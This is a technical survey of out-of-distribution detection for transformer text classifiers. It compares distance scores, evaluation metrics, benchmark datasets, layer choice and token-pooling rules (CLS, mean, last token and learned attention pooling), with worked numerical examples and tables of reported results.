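# Layer selection, pooling and score aggregation for detecting unfamiliar text with transformers

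## Measuring how far a text lies from the training data

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs that differ from the data a machine-learning model was trained on. A classifier that sorts customer messages into a fixed list of requests will give one of its labels to any text, including a message that fits none of them. A detector runs alongside the classifier and scores each incoming text. When the score passes a threshold, the system can ask the user to rephrase or hand the text to a person instead of acting on the label. Texts from the same source and task as the data used to fit the detector count as in-distribution (ID). Texts from a different source, topic or class count as out-of-distribution (OOD), or unfamiliar.

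A classifier's confidence is a poor guide to whether a text is unfamiliar. Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, trained a BERT model to recognise 150 kinds of request. It labelled 96.2% of the supported requests correctly, but a threshold on its confidence caught only 52.3% of the requests that fell outside the list. Distance-based detectors instead compare the vectors that the network computes for a new text with those it computed for the training texts, and treat a large distance as a sign of unfamiliarity. A transformer computes hundreds of vectors for even a short text, so the detector must reduce them to a single number before it can apply a threshold.

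### From a text to a grid of vectors

A transformer, the type of neural network behind almost all current language models, first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention updates every token's vector with a weighted mixture of information from other tokens, so that the vector for "bank" reflects whether the text is about rivers or loans. The vector that a layer produces for a token is called a hidden state. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the model that most research in this field builds on. Its vocabulary holds 30,000 tokens. The smaller version has 12 layers and hidden states of 768 numbers, and the larger has 24 layers and hidden states of 1,024 numbers.

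BERT is an encoder, so each token attends to the tokens on both sides of it. In a decoder, such as the GPT models, each token can use only the context on its left, because the model generates text one token at a time. Only the last token's hidden state can therefore depend on the whole text.

BERT also places a special token, CLS, in front of every text. CLS stands for no word, so its hidden state can represent the text as a whole, and the classifier uses only that vector from the last layer to compute a score for each class. Devlin and colleagues warn that the CLS vector is not a meaningful representation of a sentence without fine-tuning, the further training of the whole network on a labelled task, because BERT's original training used it only to predict whether one sentence followed another. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) cites earlier work which found that, even after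 fine-tuning, the CLS vector leaves out valuable information held in the other tokens and the intermediate layers.

The vectors form a grid with one row per layer and one column per token. *MaxPoolBERT* (2025) calls the two directions "depth" and "width". For a text of 20 tokens, including CLS, the smaller BERT's grid contains 240 vectors, or 184,320 numbers.

Reducing the grid to one number takes four choices. The first is token pooling, which reduces the vectors in one row to a single vector, for instance by keeping only the CLS vector or by averaging. The second is which row, or layer, to use. The third is the distance used to compare the pooled vector with the pooled vectors of the training texts. The fourth, needed only when more than one layer is kept, is how to combine the layers. Layer averaging takes the mean of the pooled vectors and then computes one distance, whereas score aggregation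 computes a distance for each layer and then combines the distances. The results can differ greatly. If a text deviates from the training data by +3 at one layer and by −3 at another in the same coordinate, the deviations cancel in the averaged vector, but both separate distances remain large.

### The distances

The most common distance in this literature is the Mahalanobis distance, which scales each direction by how much the training data vary along it. Suppose pooled vectors had two dimensions instead of 768. The training texts centre on (0, 0), each coordinate has a variance of 1, and the two have a correlation of 0.9, so the texts form a long, thin cloud along the diagonal. Text A lies at (2, 2) and text B at (1, −1).

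B is farther from the centre than A by Mahalanobis distance, although A is twice as far by Euclidean distance (2.83 against 1.41). The cloud has a variance of 1.9 along the diagonal, where A lies, and 0.1 across it, where B lies. Dividing each squared Euclidean distance by the matching variance gives 8/1.9 ≈ 4.2 for A and 2/0.1 = 20 for B. The square roots of these are the Mahalanobis distances, about 2.1 and 4.5. Each coordinate of B is only one standard deviation from the mean, but no ordinary training text has that combination of coordinates.

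With class labels available, the usual version measures the distance to the nearest class. Write $z$ for the pooled vector of the new text, $z_1, \dots, z_N$ for those of the training texts, $y_i$ for the class of training text $i$, and $\mu_c$ for the mean vector of class $c$. Then

$$d_{\text{class}}(z) = \min_{c}\,(z-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu_c), \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}(z_i-\mu_c)(z_i-\mu_c)^\top .$$

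This is the squared distance; most papers leave out the root, which does not affect the ranking of texts. All classes share the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which pools their spread around their own means. Larson and colleagues' dataset shows why sharing is practical. It has 100 training texts per class, and a covariance matrix fitted to 100 vectors of 768 dimensions has no inverse, so a separate matrix for each class would need adjusting before use. A shared matrix can also lack an inverse if it is fitted to too few texts. *Contrastive Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pretrained Transformers* (Zhou, Liu and Chen, 2021) fitted means and covariance on validation sets, the smallest with 545 texts, and used a pseudo-inverse, which exists for any matrix.

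The formula varies between papers. *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* (2023) defines the distance with a separate covariance matrix for each class. Colombo, Gomes and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection*, replace the minimum over classes with the distance to the class that the classifier predicts, which they found slightly better. Some researchers also negate the distance, so that higher scores mean more familiar text. The formula in Zhou and colleagues' paper has a minus sign, which conflicts with their statement that higher scores mean OOD.

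Without class labels, one mean $\mu$ and one covariance matrix $\Sigma_0$ describe all the training texts together:

$$d_{\text{free}}(z) = (z-\mu)^\top \Sigma_0^{-1} (z-\mu).$$

*AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) uses this form, on averaged token vectors, as a baseline for summarisation and translation models, which have no classes. However, the label-free distance doesn't capture gaps between classes. For example, if two equally large classes are centred on (−5, 0) and (5, 0), each with a variance of 1 in every direction, a text at (0, 0) has a squared class-wise distance of 25. Its label-free distance is zero because it lies on the overall mean, even though there is hardly any training text there.

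Both versions suit training data that form roughly elliptical clouds. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, tested this on image classifiers and found that the vectors of each class failed a statistical test for the Gaussian distribution. Their alternative assumes no shape. It scales every vector to length 1, sorts the training vectors by distance from the new one, and returns the distance to the $k$-th closest:

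$$d_{k}(z) = \lVert \hat z - \hat z_{(k)} \rVert_2, \qquad \hat z = z / \lVert z \rVert_2 .$$

A larger $k$ makes the score less sensitive to a single odd training example. Sun and colleagues chose $k = 50$ for one image dataset and $k = 200$ for another. The method has to store every training vector, whereas the class-wise Mahalanobis distance needs only the class means and one matrix.

Zhou and colleagues also tried the maximum cosine similarity, which compares directions and ignores length:

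$$d_{\cos}(z) = -\max_{i}\, \frac{z^\top z_i}{\lVert z\rVert_2\,\lVert z_i\rVert_2} .$$

The maximum cosine similarity to the training texts and the nearest-neighbour distance with $k = 1$ on vectors scaled to length 1 give the same ranking of texts from nearest to farthest, because the squared Euclidean distance between two such vectors equals 2 minus twice their cosine similarity.

### The default recipe

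A standard procedure for text classifiers had emerged by 2021, and most later work on layers and pooling challenges it.

1. Fine-tune a pretrained encoder on the labelled ID texts.
2. Run the ID texts through it and keep the CLS vector of the last layer for each.
3. Compute the class means and the shared covariance matrix.
4. Score a new text by its class-wise Mahalanobis distance.
5. Set the threshold so that 95% of ID texts fall below it.

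No step needs an OOD example, which matters because nobody can list in advance everything users might type. The threshold from the last step will wrongly flag about 5% of ordinary messages, or about 500 a day for a service that receives 10,000. It should be set on ID texts that played no part in step 3. Training texts lie closer to means and covariances fitted on them than fresh texts do, so a threshold set on them would produce more false alarms than planned. The problem is worse with nearest neighbours, because the closest training vector to a training text is its own, at distance zero.

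In *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021) tested the recipe on requests to dialogue systems and found Euclidean distance far weaker than the Mahalanobis variants. Zhou and colleagues used the recipe as a starting point for a new training method. With a large RoBERTa model, a successor of BERT, and ordinary fine-tuning, a detector based on the classifier's highest class probability wrongly accepted 35.0% of OOD texts when it accepted 95% of ID texts. A detector based on the Mahalanobis distance wrongly accepted 7.3%. Both figures are averages over four ID datasets.

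### AUROC and FPR95

Two measures appear in nearly every experiment. One is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen OOD text gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen ID text. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance, though many papers report it as a percentage. AUROC is convenient for comparing detectors because it doesn't require a threshold, but anyone deploying a detector still has to choose one.

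FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold where the true positive rate is 95%, so its meaning depends on which class is "positive". Colombo and colleagues count OOD texts as positives, so their FPR95 is the share of ordinary texts that the detector flags when it catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones. Hofmann and colleagues count ID texts as positives, so theirs is the share of unfamiliar texts that the detector fails to flag when it accepts 95% of ordinary ones.

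The choice of positive class can change FPR95 substantially. Suppose that of 100 ID texts, 90 score 1 and 10 score 9, while 100 OOD texts all score 5. With OOD as the positive class, catching the OOD texts requires a threshold just below 5, which also flags the ten high-scoring ID texts, so FPR95 is 10%. With ID as the positive class, accepting 95% of ID texts requires a threshold above 9, which also accepts every OOD text, so FPR95 is 100%. The AUROC is 0.9 in both cases.

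Real detectors are less extreme, but which of two methods looks better can still depend on the convention. Podolskiy and colleagues report FPR95 under both conventions on Larson and colleagues' requests. With OOD as positive, a detector based on the confidence of an LSTM, an older type of network, did better than one based on the ratio of two language models' probabilities, at 31.2% against 37.0%. With ID as positive, the LSTM detector did clearly worse, at 50.7% against 39.9%.

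Zhou and colleagues report "FAR95" with ID texts as positives, while Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, use the same abbreviation with OOD texts as positives. FPR95 values from different papers can therefore be compared only after checking each paper's definition.

### Two kinds of unfamiliar text, and the datasets

Arora, Huang and He divide the features of a text into semantic features, which help to predict the label, and background features, which do not. In a background shift, the style, length or source changes while the task stays the same. For example, a sentiment classifier trained on film reviews may receive book reviews, which contain much the same words of praise but have "book" in place of "movie". In a semantic shift, the topic or class is new while the style and source stay the same, as when a flight-booking system gets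 a request for meal vouchers. Real texts often shift in both ways at once.

The distinction matters because a detector can do well on one kind of shift and poorly on the other. Arora, Huang and He compared a classifier's confidence with perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model trained on the ID texts predicts the words of the new one. With short film reviews as ID and long ones as OOD, perplexity reached an AUROC of 0.979 and confidence 0.662. With unseen news categories as OOD, confidence reached 0.789 and perplexity 0.602. They attribute this to confidence following the features tied to the label and missing changes in the background, whereas perplexity reacts to everything in the text. *Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness* (2023) reports that several detectors did worse than chance when a model trained on short film reviews received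 Yelp reviews of businesses, probably because the longer reviews contain more sentiment cues and make the classifier more confident. A distance-based detector's performance depends on which features, label-related or background, remain in the hidden states it uses.

Four datasets come up again and again. The sizes of the first three follow Zhou and colleagues' splits.

| Dataset | Texts | Classes | Training texts | ID test texts |
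|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Short film reviews, positive or negative | 2 | 67,349 | 1,821 |
| IMDB | Long film reviews, positive or negative | 2 | 22,500 | 25,000 |
| 20 Newsgroups | Posts to online discussion groups, by topic | 20 | 15,056 | 1,896 |
| CLINC150 | Short requests to a digital assistant | 150 | 15,000 | 4,500 |

Researchers usually train on one of the first three and take the OOD texts from another dataset. Whether SST-2 and IMDB count as OOD relative to each other depends on how OOD is defined. Arora, Huang and He treat the pair as a background shift. Zhou and colleagues reserve the term OOD for texts outside the known classes, so they exclude the pair because a sentiment classifier can label both.

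The test set of CLINC150, a dataset by Larson and colleagues, includes 1,000 out-of-scope requests such as "how are my sports teams doing". These were crowdsourced in the same way as the supported requests, so the style matches and the shift is mostly semantic. The dataset is still in use, for example in *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding* (2026). Podolskiy and colleagues found that wrong labels in the dataset caused the worst mistakes of their best detector. For example, a request for today's weather forecast is labeled out of scope, although the assistant supports weather questions.

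The distance between the OOD texts and the training data often affects results more than the choice of detector. For a model trained on 20 Newsgroups, Zhou and colleagues' Mahalanobis detector reached an average AUROC of 0.983 against texts from other tasks. When they held out one of the 20 topics and used it as the OOD set, the AUROC fell to 0.772. A near-perfect result on texts from another dataset is therefore weak evidence that a detector will recognize new topics from the same source as the training data.

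### The oracle layer

The distance formulas can be applied at any layer, not just the last. *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* reports results for distances computed at every layer of a model fine-tuned on SST-2, using several OOD datasets. The AUROC varied widely from layer to layer, and the last layer was rarely the best.

The oracle layer is the one with the highest AUROC on the test data. Finding it takes labelled examples of the texts the detector is meant to catch, and a different OOD dataset may give a different layer. Lee and colleagues, who brought the Mahalanobis distance to image classifiers in 2018, also used OOD examples, in their case to learn how much weight to give each layer. A real user has no such examples. The oracle's AUROC is still worth computing because it is the upper limit for any rule that selects a single layer. A method that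 combines several layers can in principle exceed it.

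## Turning token vectors into one vector: CLS, mean and last token

The common pooling rules are all weighted averages. If $h_1, \dots, h_n$ are the hidden states of a text's $n$ tokens at some layer, the pooled vector is

$$z = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i h_i, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i = 1 .$$

The weights depend only on a token's position and the length of the text, never on what the token is.

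| Rule | Weight of token $i$ | Weights for a four-token text |
|---|---|---|
| CLS | 1 for the first token, 0 for the rest | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| Mean | $1/n$ | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 |
| Last token | 1 for the last token, 0 for the rest | 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| Position-weighted mean | $i/(1+2+\dots+n)$ | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 |

### The CLS vector

RoBERTa's pretraining leaves out BERT's sentence-pair task, so it doesn't train the first token's vector to summarise the text. Fine-tuning trains the CLS vector in both models to separate the known classes. This can weaken features that don't help with that separation, even if they would reveal an unfamiliar text.

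*Holistic Sentence Embeddings for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Chen, Bi and colleagues, 2022) measured this loss by probing, which means training a small classifier to predict a property of a sentence from its vector. The vectors came from the last layer of a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on SST-2. Probes predicted sentence length with 48.6% accuracy from the CLS vector and 61.7% from the mean of all token vectors. Over ten properties, including word order and verb tense, the average accuracies were 56.3% and 59.8%. Length and word order are mostly background features for a sentiment classifier, so a text that differs from the training data only in such features may have a CLS vector close to those of ordinary texts.

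### The mean

Averaging uses every token vector but discards their spread around the mean. For example, a text with token vectors (3, 0) and (−3, 0) has the same mean as a text whose two token vectors are both (0, 0).

Hara, Kurita and colleagues (2026), in *Why Mean Pooling Works*, measured how often real texts collide in this way. For each pair of texts they computed $(1-d_\mu)\,d_\Sigma$, where $d_\mu$ is the distance between the two means and $d_\Sigma$ the distance between the covariance matrices of the token vectors, both scaled from 0 to 1. The product is high when two texts have similar means but differently spread tokens. Over 499,500 pairs of Wikipedia texts it averaged 0.396 for BERT, but only 0.029 and 0.018 for the base versions of E5 and GTE, two embedding models built on BERT using contrastive training, which pulls the vectors of matching texts together and pushes those of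 other texts apart. But one embedding model built on MiniLM, a small encoder, scored worse than MiniLM itself (0.313 against 0.242). Still, averaging can hurt a detector more on plain BERT than on a good embedding model. Hofmann and colleagues use attention pooling to try to preserve the differences between tokens.

Mean-pooled vectors also tend to resemble one another. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Summarization* (2025) reports very low variance among them, attributes this to common words that appear in every text, and switches to CLS instead. Low variance alone doesn't hurt a Mahalanobis detector, because multiplying by the inverse covariance cancels any uniform shrinking. Cosine similarity lacks this correction, so a large component shared by all texts pushes every similarity towards 1.

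### The last token in decoder models

A decoder has no equivalent of CLS at the front. With causal attention, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the first token's hidden state is identical for all texts that begin with the same token, and many tokenizers put the same start marker in front of every text. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that, beyond a certain layer, the first token's vector points in almost the same direction for any input, even when the opening words differ.

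In a decoder, the last token can attend to the whole text. *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings* (2025), a survey, gives this as the reason last-token pooling is the most common choice for decoders. Detection research has also adopted it. *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2023) applied Mahalanobis and cosine detectors to LLaMA models, using the last token's vector where earlier work had used CLS.

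Pretraining, however, optimises that vector to predict the next token. *LLM-based Embeddings* (2026) argues that texts with different meanings but similar endings may therefore get similar vectors. For example, similar tokens could follow "Cancel my flight to Oslo, thanks" and "Who wrote this sonnet, thanks", but a detector for a travel assistant needs to tell the two requests apart.

Some embedding models append an end-of-sequence (EOS) token and use its hidden state instead of the last word's. This works best when the model has been trained to represent the whole text at that position. Qwen3 Embedding, for instance, keeps causal attention but trains the last token's state directly as the text's embedding, as *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* (2026) describes. An ordinary language model has had no such training. In its pretraining data, an unrelated document usually follows an end-of-text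 marker, so pretraining does little to teach the model to store a summary there.

The position-weighted mean is a compromise between mean and last-token pooling. *Large Language Models Are Overparameterized Text Encoders* (2024) credits it to Muennighoff (2022), who gave later tokens more weight because their hidden states can draw on more of the text. In a text of 100 tokens, the last ten get 19% of the weight and the first ten about 1%. An odd phrase at the start therefore has little effect on the pooled vector unless later tokens pick up information from it through attention.

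### Padding, special tokens and very large activations

Software usually processes texts in batches and fills the shorter ones with padding tokens. The model outputs vectors for these positions too. If the code includes them in the mean, three quarters of the vectors averaged for a 10-token text padded to 40 come from padding, and the text's anomaly score depends on which other texts are in its batch. Last-token pooling has a similar problem when the padding is on the right, because the final position then holds padding. The code must find the last real token instead.

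Markers such as CLS are less harmful but not negligible. In a request with six word tokens, BERT's two markers (CLS and a separator at the end) are a quarter of the tokens averaged. Instruction tokens in front of the text also dilute the mean, so *LLM2Vec* (BehnamGhader, Adlakha and colleagues, 2024) leaves them out.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that a few numbers in the hidden states of many decoders are thousands of times larger in magnitude than the rest. In LLaMA2-13B they occur in two fixed coordinates out of 5,120, and only at the first token. Their averages over 100 sequences were about −1,278 and −788, with little variation, while a typical number has a magnitude of about 0.4.

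In a mean over $n$ tokens, the larger of the two contributes $-1278/n$, which is −128 for a 10-token text and −12.8 for a 100-token text. This coordinate therefore effectively encodes text length, and a Euclidean nearest-neighbour detector on these means would mostly match texts of similar length. Mahalanobis distance rescales the coordinate so that it no longer dominates, but it still depends on length. For example, if the shortest training text has ten tokens, a four-token text would have a value of about −320, far outside the training range.

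The large values appear after a few layers, stay almost constant through the middle of the network and fade in the last few layers, so the distortion is strongest for a detector that uses intermediate layers. Leaving the first token out of the mean solves the problem for LLaMA2-13B, but in LLaMA2-7B the first full stop or line break also has very large values, and in Mistral-7B some words such as "and" or "of" do as well. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) observed these values in Gemma-2-9B only when the input began with the start marker, so the tokenizer needs the same start-marker setting when the detector is fitted and when it scores text. Dropping the affected tokens should lose little information, since their vectors are nearly the same for every text. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, compare these vectors to fixed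 parameters of the model.

### How length alone can change the score

A mean can depend on length even without extreme values. Suppose that the token vectors of ordinary texts are independent draws with covariance $C$ around a common centre. The mean of $n$ such vectors has covariance $C/n$, so short texts scatter more widely than long ones. A detector fits a single covariance matrix to training texts of all lengths, which under this assumption is $C$ times the average of $1/n$ over those texts. Write $a$ for that average and $D$ for the number of dimensions. The expected squared Mahalanobis distance of an ordinary text of length $n$ is then

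$$\mathbb{E}\left[d_{\text{free}}(z)\right] = \operatorname{tr}\!\left((aC)^{-1}\,\tfrac{1}{n}C\right) = \frac{D}{a\,n}.$$

If half the training texts have 10 tokens and half have 40, $a$ is 0.0625. With 768 dimensions, the expected distance is about 1,229 for a 10-token text and 307 for a 40-token text. An ordinary five-token text would have an expected distance of about 2,458. Almost all false alarms would be short texts, and a long unfamiliar text could score below the threshold.

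Real token vectors are not independent, because attention mixes them and a text usually stays on one subject. If any two tokens in a text have correlation $\rho$, each coordinate of the mean has a variance proportional to $(1-\rho)/n + \rho$. The variance at 10 tokens is four times the variance at 40 tokens if $\rho = 0$, but only 7% higher if $\rho = 0.5$. The size of the effect of text length on variance therefore has to be measured.

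The closest measurement is by Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*. They cut 20,000 Reddit comments to their first 10, 20, 40, 80 or 150 words and averaged the last-layer token vectors of DeBERTa-v3, a later relative of BERT. The average cosine similarity between comments rose from 0.904 at 10 words to 0.968 at 150. For vectors scaled to length 1, this means the average squared distance fell threefold, from 0.192 to 0.064. The simple model, in which token vectors are independent, predicts roughly a fifteenfold reduction, so the effect is real but much weaker than predicted. It also varies between encoders. Similarity rose from 0.452 to 0.612 with the embedding model BGE, but stayed between 0.125 and 0.151 with another, mpnet.

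The average vector also shifted with text length, which does not follow from the $1/n$ argument. After Liu and Shu subtracted the overall average vector, the DeBERTa similarity was 0.337 at 10 words, 0.026 at 40 and 0.321 at 150. So very short comments share one region away from the overall average, and very long ones share another. A detector fitted mostly to medium-length texts might flag both.

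*Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) disputes that length itself is the cause. In its experiments, embeddings crowded together much more sharply when texts were lengthened by joining random sentences than when they were lengthened by repeating the same ones. This fits the averaging argument quite well, since a repeated sentence adds few new independent vectors to the mean.

None of these experiments measured false alarms in a detector, but anyone with a detector can check for the effect without OOD examples by plotting the scores of held-out ID texts against their length. Liu and Shu corrected their similarity measure by computing it separately within five length groups, and a detector could likewise use a separate threshold for each group. This correction discards useful information when an unusual length is itself a sign of unfamiliarity, as with a 300-word message to an assistant that normally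 gets ten-word requests.

### CLS against the mean in detection experiments

In *Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection via Pre-trained Transformers*, Xu, Ren and colleagues (2021) compared CLS with the mean in models without fine-tuning. They ran unlabelled ID texts through the base versions of BERT and RoBERTa, pooled the tokens at each layer and fitted a one-class SVM, which learns a boundary around most of the training vectors. One test used film reviews from SST as ID and 500 texts from each of four other datasets as OOD. The other used CLINC150, with its out-of-scope requests as OOD. CLS performed better than the mean in every comparison at the top layer, but the mean was often better at lower layers.

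Chen and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on four classification datasets, scored texts by Mahalanobis distance and averaged the results over five training runs. At the last layer, mean pooling did slightly better overall, with an average AUROC of 0.970 against 0.967.

| Last-layer AUROC | Score | ID texts | CLS | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, not fine-tuned (Xu and colleagues) | One-class SVM | SST | 0.927 | 0.817 |
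| RoBERTa, not fine-tuned (Xu and colleagues) | One-class SVM | SST | 0.898 | 0.878 |
| BERT, not fine-tuned (Xu and colleagues) | One-class SVM | CLINC150 | 0.615 | 0.602 |
| RoBERTa, not fine-tuned (Xu and colleagues) | One-class SVM | CLINC150 | 0.534 | 0.516 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned (Chen and colleagues) | Mahalanobis | SST-2 | 0.919 | 0.931 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned (Chen and colleagues) | Mahalanobis | IMDB | 0.992 | 0.997 |
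| RoBERTa, fine-tuned (Chen and colleagues) | Mahalanobis | TREC-10 (questions) | 0.991 | 0.983 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned (Chen and colleagues) | Mahalanobis | 20 Newsgroups | 0.968 | 0.971 |

Comparing BERT's gap of 0.110 with the later result exaggerates the reversal, because much of that gap is specific to BERT. RoBERTa is the only model for which both papers compare CLS with the mean at the last layer. On film reviews, its CLS vector does better than the mean by 0.020 without fine-tuning and worse by 0.013 with it, a change of about 0.03. Xu and colleagues guess that BERT's sentence-pair task explains why its CLS vectors do better than RoBERTa's, which would also explain BERT's larger gap.

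The choice of OOD texts probably doesn't explain the remaining difference, because Chen and colleagues tested their SST-2 model on six OOD datasets, including all four that Xu and colleagues used.

Fine-tuning is a plausible cause, given what it does to the CLS vector, but so is the scoring method. Xu and colleagues also computed a Mahalanobis distance at every layer from the mean-pooled vectors and gave only these 12 distances to the one-class SVM. On SST the AUROC reached 0.933 for BERT and 0.998 for RoBERTa, so the means did contain enough information to separate the texts, even though an SVM on the raw last-layer means had not separated them well. However, this comparison changes the number of layers as well as the score, and Euclidean distances did almost as well as Mahalanobis distances for RoBERTa (0.995). Separating the effects of fine-tuning and scoring would require testing both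 scoring methods on the same layer of the same model before and after fine-tuning.

### End-of-sequence pooling in Text-ADBench

*TEXT-ADBENCH* (Xiao and Fan, 2026) is the largest comparison of pooling rules for detection. Xiao and Fan built 12 tasks from eight labelled text collections by treating some classes as normal and others as anomalies. In one task, abstracts of psychology papers are normal and those from other sciences are anomalous. They tested seven conventional detectors, including nearest neighbours and the one-class SVM, and three neural ones, all trained only on normal texts. They did not test Mahalanobis distance.

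A third comparison, from the benchmark, weakens the idea that the mean beats CLS only after fine-tuning. With BERT-large used without fine-tuning, the mean reached an average AUROC of 0.677 over all tasks and detectors, compared with 0.635 for CLS. Most of the lead came from the Reuters news task (0.803 against 0.601) and three tasks with encyclopedia entries.

For decoders, Xiao and Fan compared EOS pooling, the mean and the position-weighted mean on three versions each of LLaMA-2, LLaMA-3 and Mistral. All nine models were made with LLM2Vec, BehnamGhader and colleagues' procedure for turning a decoder into an embedding model. LLM2Vec first removes the causal restriction, so that every token can attend to the whole text, and then trains the model to predict hidden tokens from the text on both sides. The first version of each model gets only these two steps. The second adds contrastive training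 without labels, in which the model processes each sentence twice with random parts of the network switched off and learns to give both passes similar mean vectors. The third instead adds contrastive training on labelled pairs of texts.

Averaging Xiao and Fan's AUROC values over the 12 tasks gives the following results.

| Model | Further training | EOS | Mean | Weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
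| LLaMA-2 | Hidden tokens only | 0.607 | 0.627 | 0.621 |
| LLaMA-2 | Plus unlabelled contrastive | 0.798 | 0.739 | 0.738 |
| LLaMA-2 | Plus labelled contrastive | 0.808 | 0.780 | 0.779 |
| LLaMA-3 | Hidden tokens only | 0.756 | 0.711 | 0.710 |
| LLaMA-3 | Plus unlabelled contrastive | 0.683 | 0.713 | 0.714 |
| LLaMA-3 | Plus labelled contrastive | 0.792 | 0.808 | 0.802 |
| Mistral | Hidden tokens only | 0.762 | 0.714 | 0.705 |
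| Mistral | Plus unlabelled contrastive | 0.763 | 0.691 | 0.689 |
| Mistral | Plus labelled contrastive | 0.793 | 0.763 | 0.760 |

EOS pooling beats the mean for six of the nine models, by up to 0.072. The two kinds of mean hardly differ. Xiao and Fan describe EOS as having a significant advantage in most cases, but the advantage is uneven across tasks. For LLaMA-2 with labelled contrastive training, about 90% of it comes from two of the 12 tasks (spam among text messages and the psychology abstracts).

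The length effect may explain why EOS beats the mean for all nine models on the spam task, in one case by 0.837 to 0.654. Spam messages tend to be longer than ordinary ones, so their means should scatter less and look more familiar. Averages of GloVe vectors, an older method that gives each word the same vector in any context, score below chance, at 0.403. But BERT doesn't fit this explanation, because its CLS vectors (0.418) do worse than its means (0.518). A test on messages matched for length would show whether length is the cause.

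The usual argument for the last token is that only its vector can depend on the whole text. This cannot explain the advantage of EOS here, because LLM2Vec removes the causal restriction and lets every token's vector depend on the whole text. The unlabelled contrastive step did not favour EOS either, since it trained the mean. After that step, EOS went from trailing to leading in LLaMA-2, and from leading to trailing in LLaMA-3. On MTEB, a benchmark of embedding tasks such as search and clustering, BehnamGhader and colleagues found that the mean worked best for models of this kind. It is therefore unclear why EOS leads in anomaly detection, and there is little reason to expect the same lead in a decoder without the extra training.

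Comparisons on unmodified decoders instead tend to favour the mean over the last token, though on other tasks. On a 15-task subset of MTEB, BehnamGhader and colleagues found that the plain or weighted mean beat EOS with causal attention intact. Agarwal (2026), in *PoolBench*, tested 19 pooling rules on Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, using classifiers for 17 properties, such as a bureaucratic tone, mostly in passages of 300 to 500 tokens. The best rule reached an average AUROC of 0.780 and the last token 0.764. The plain mean was in the leading group, and the first token was among the weakest. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found that the mean beat the last token at recognising sentiment in three models, but only by 0.006 to 0.015, and no difference was statistically significant. These classifiers learn from labelled examples which directions matter, so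 they could learn to ignore a coordinate that depends on length. Such a coordinate may still distort the score of a distance-based detector, which has no labels to learn from.

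## Learned pooling that keeps differences between tokens

CLS, mean and last-token pooling weight tokens by position, regardless of content. Hofmann and colleagues designed AP-OOD (attention pooling for OOD detection) to learn the weights from in-distribution texts. They motivate it with an artificial example in which averaging completely hides the anomaly.

Each text in the example has two tokens, each represented by a vector with two coordinates. In ID texts, one token lies near (1, 1) and the other near (−1, −1). In OOD texts, the tokens lie near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Every OOD token is far from every ID token, but the mean is close to (0, 0) for both kinds of text, so a detector that uses only the mean cannot separate them.

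The ID and OOD texts differ in the covariance of their token vectors. The two coordinates rise together within ID texts and move in opposite directions within OOD texts. Real texts can come fairly close to this pattern. On the 0-to-1 scale that Hara and colleagues use to measure such collisions, one pair of unrelated Wikipedia sentences scored 0.618 with BERT but 0.024 with GTE, a contrastively trained embedding model whose token vectors lie close together within each text. If all the token vectors in a text were identical, any set of weights would give the same pooled vector. Learned pooling should therefore help most with models that have had no contrastive training, like those Hofmann and colleagues tested.

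### Attention inside the Mahalanobis distance

AP-OOD starts from the label-free Mahalanobis distance, written as a sum of squared projections. Let $v_j$ be the unit eigenvectors of the covariance matrix $\Sigma_0$ and $\lambda_j$ its eigenvalues, which are the variances along those directions. With $w_j = v_j/\sqrt{\lambda_j}$ and $D$ dimensions,

$$d_{\text{free}}(z) = \sum_{j=1}^{D} \left(w_j^\top z - w_j^\top \mu\right)^2 .$$

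Each term projects the pooled vector $z$ and the training mean $\mu$ onto one direction and squares the difference. So far, $z$ has been the mean of the token vectors $h_1, \dots, h_n$, and every projection has used the same $z$.

The next step gives each projection its own pooling. The vector $w_j$ becomes a query that also determines how much each token counts:

$$a_j = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_{ji}\, w_j^\top h_i, \qquad \alpha_{ji} = \frac{\exp(\beta\, w_j^\top h_i)}{\sum_{k=1}^{n} \exp(\beta\, w_j^\top h_k)} .$$

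The weights $\alpha_{ji}$ are a softmax, so they are positive and sum to 1. Tokens that point in the direction of the query get more weight, and a larger $\beta$ concentrates the weight on fewer tokens. (Hofmann and colleagues call $\beta$ the inverse temperature.)

The reference point needs the same treatment. AP-OOD joins the tokens of all training texts into one long sequence and pools it with the same query, which gives a number $b_j$ in place of $w_j^\top\mu$. With $M$ queries, or heads, the distance is

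$$d_{\text{AP}} = \sum_{j=1}^{M} (a_j - b_j)^2 .$$

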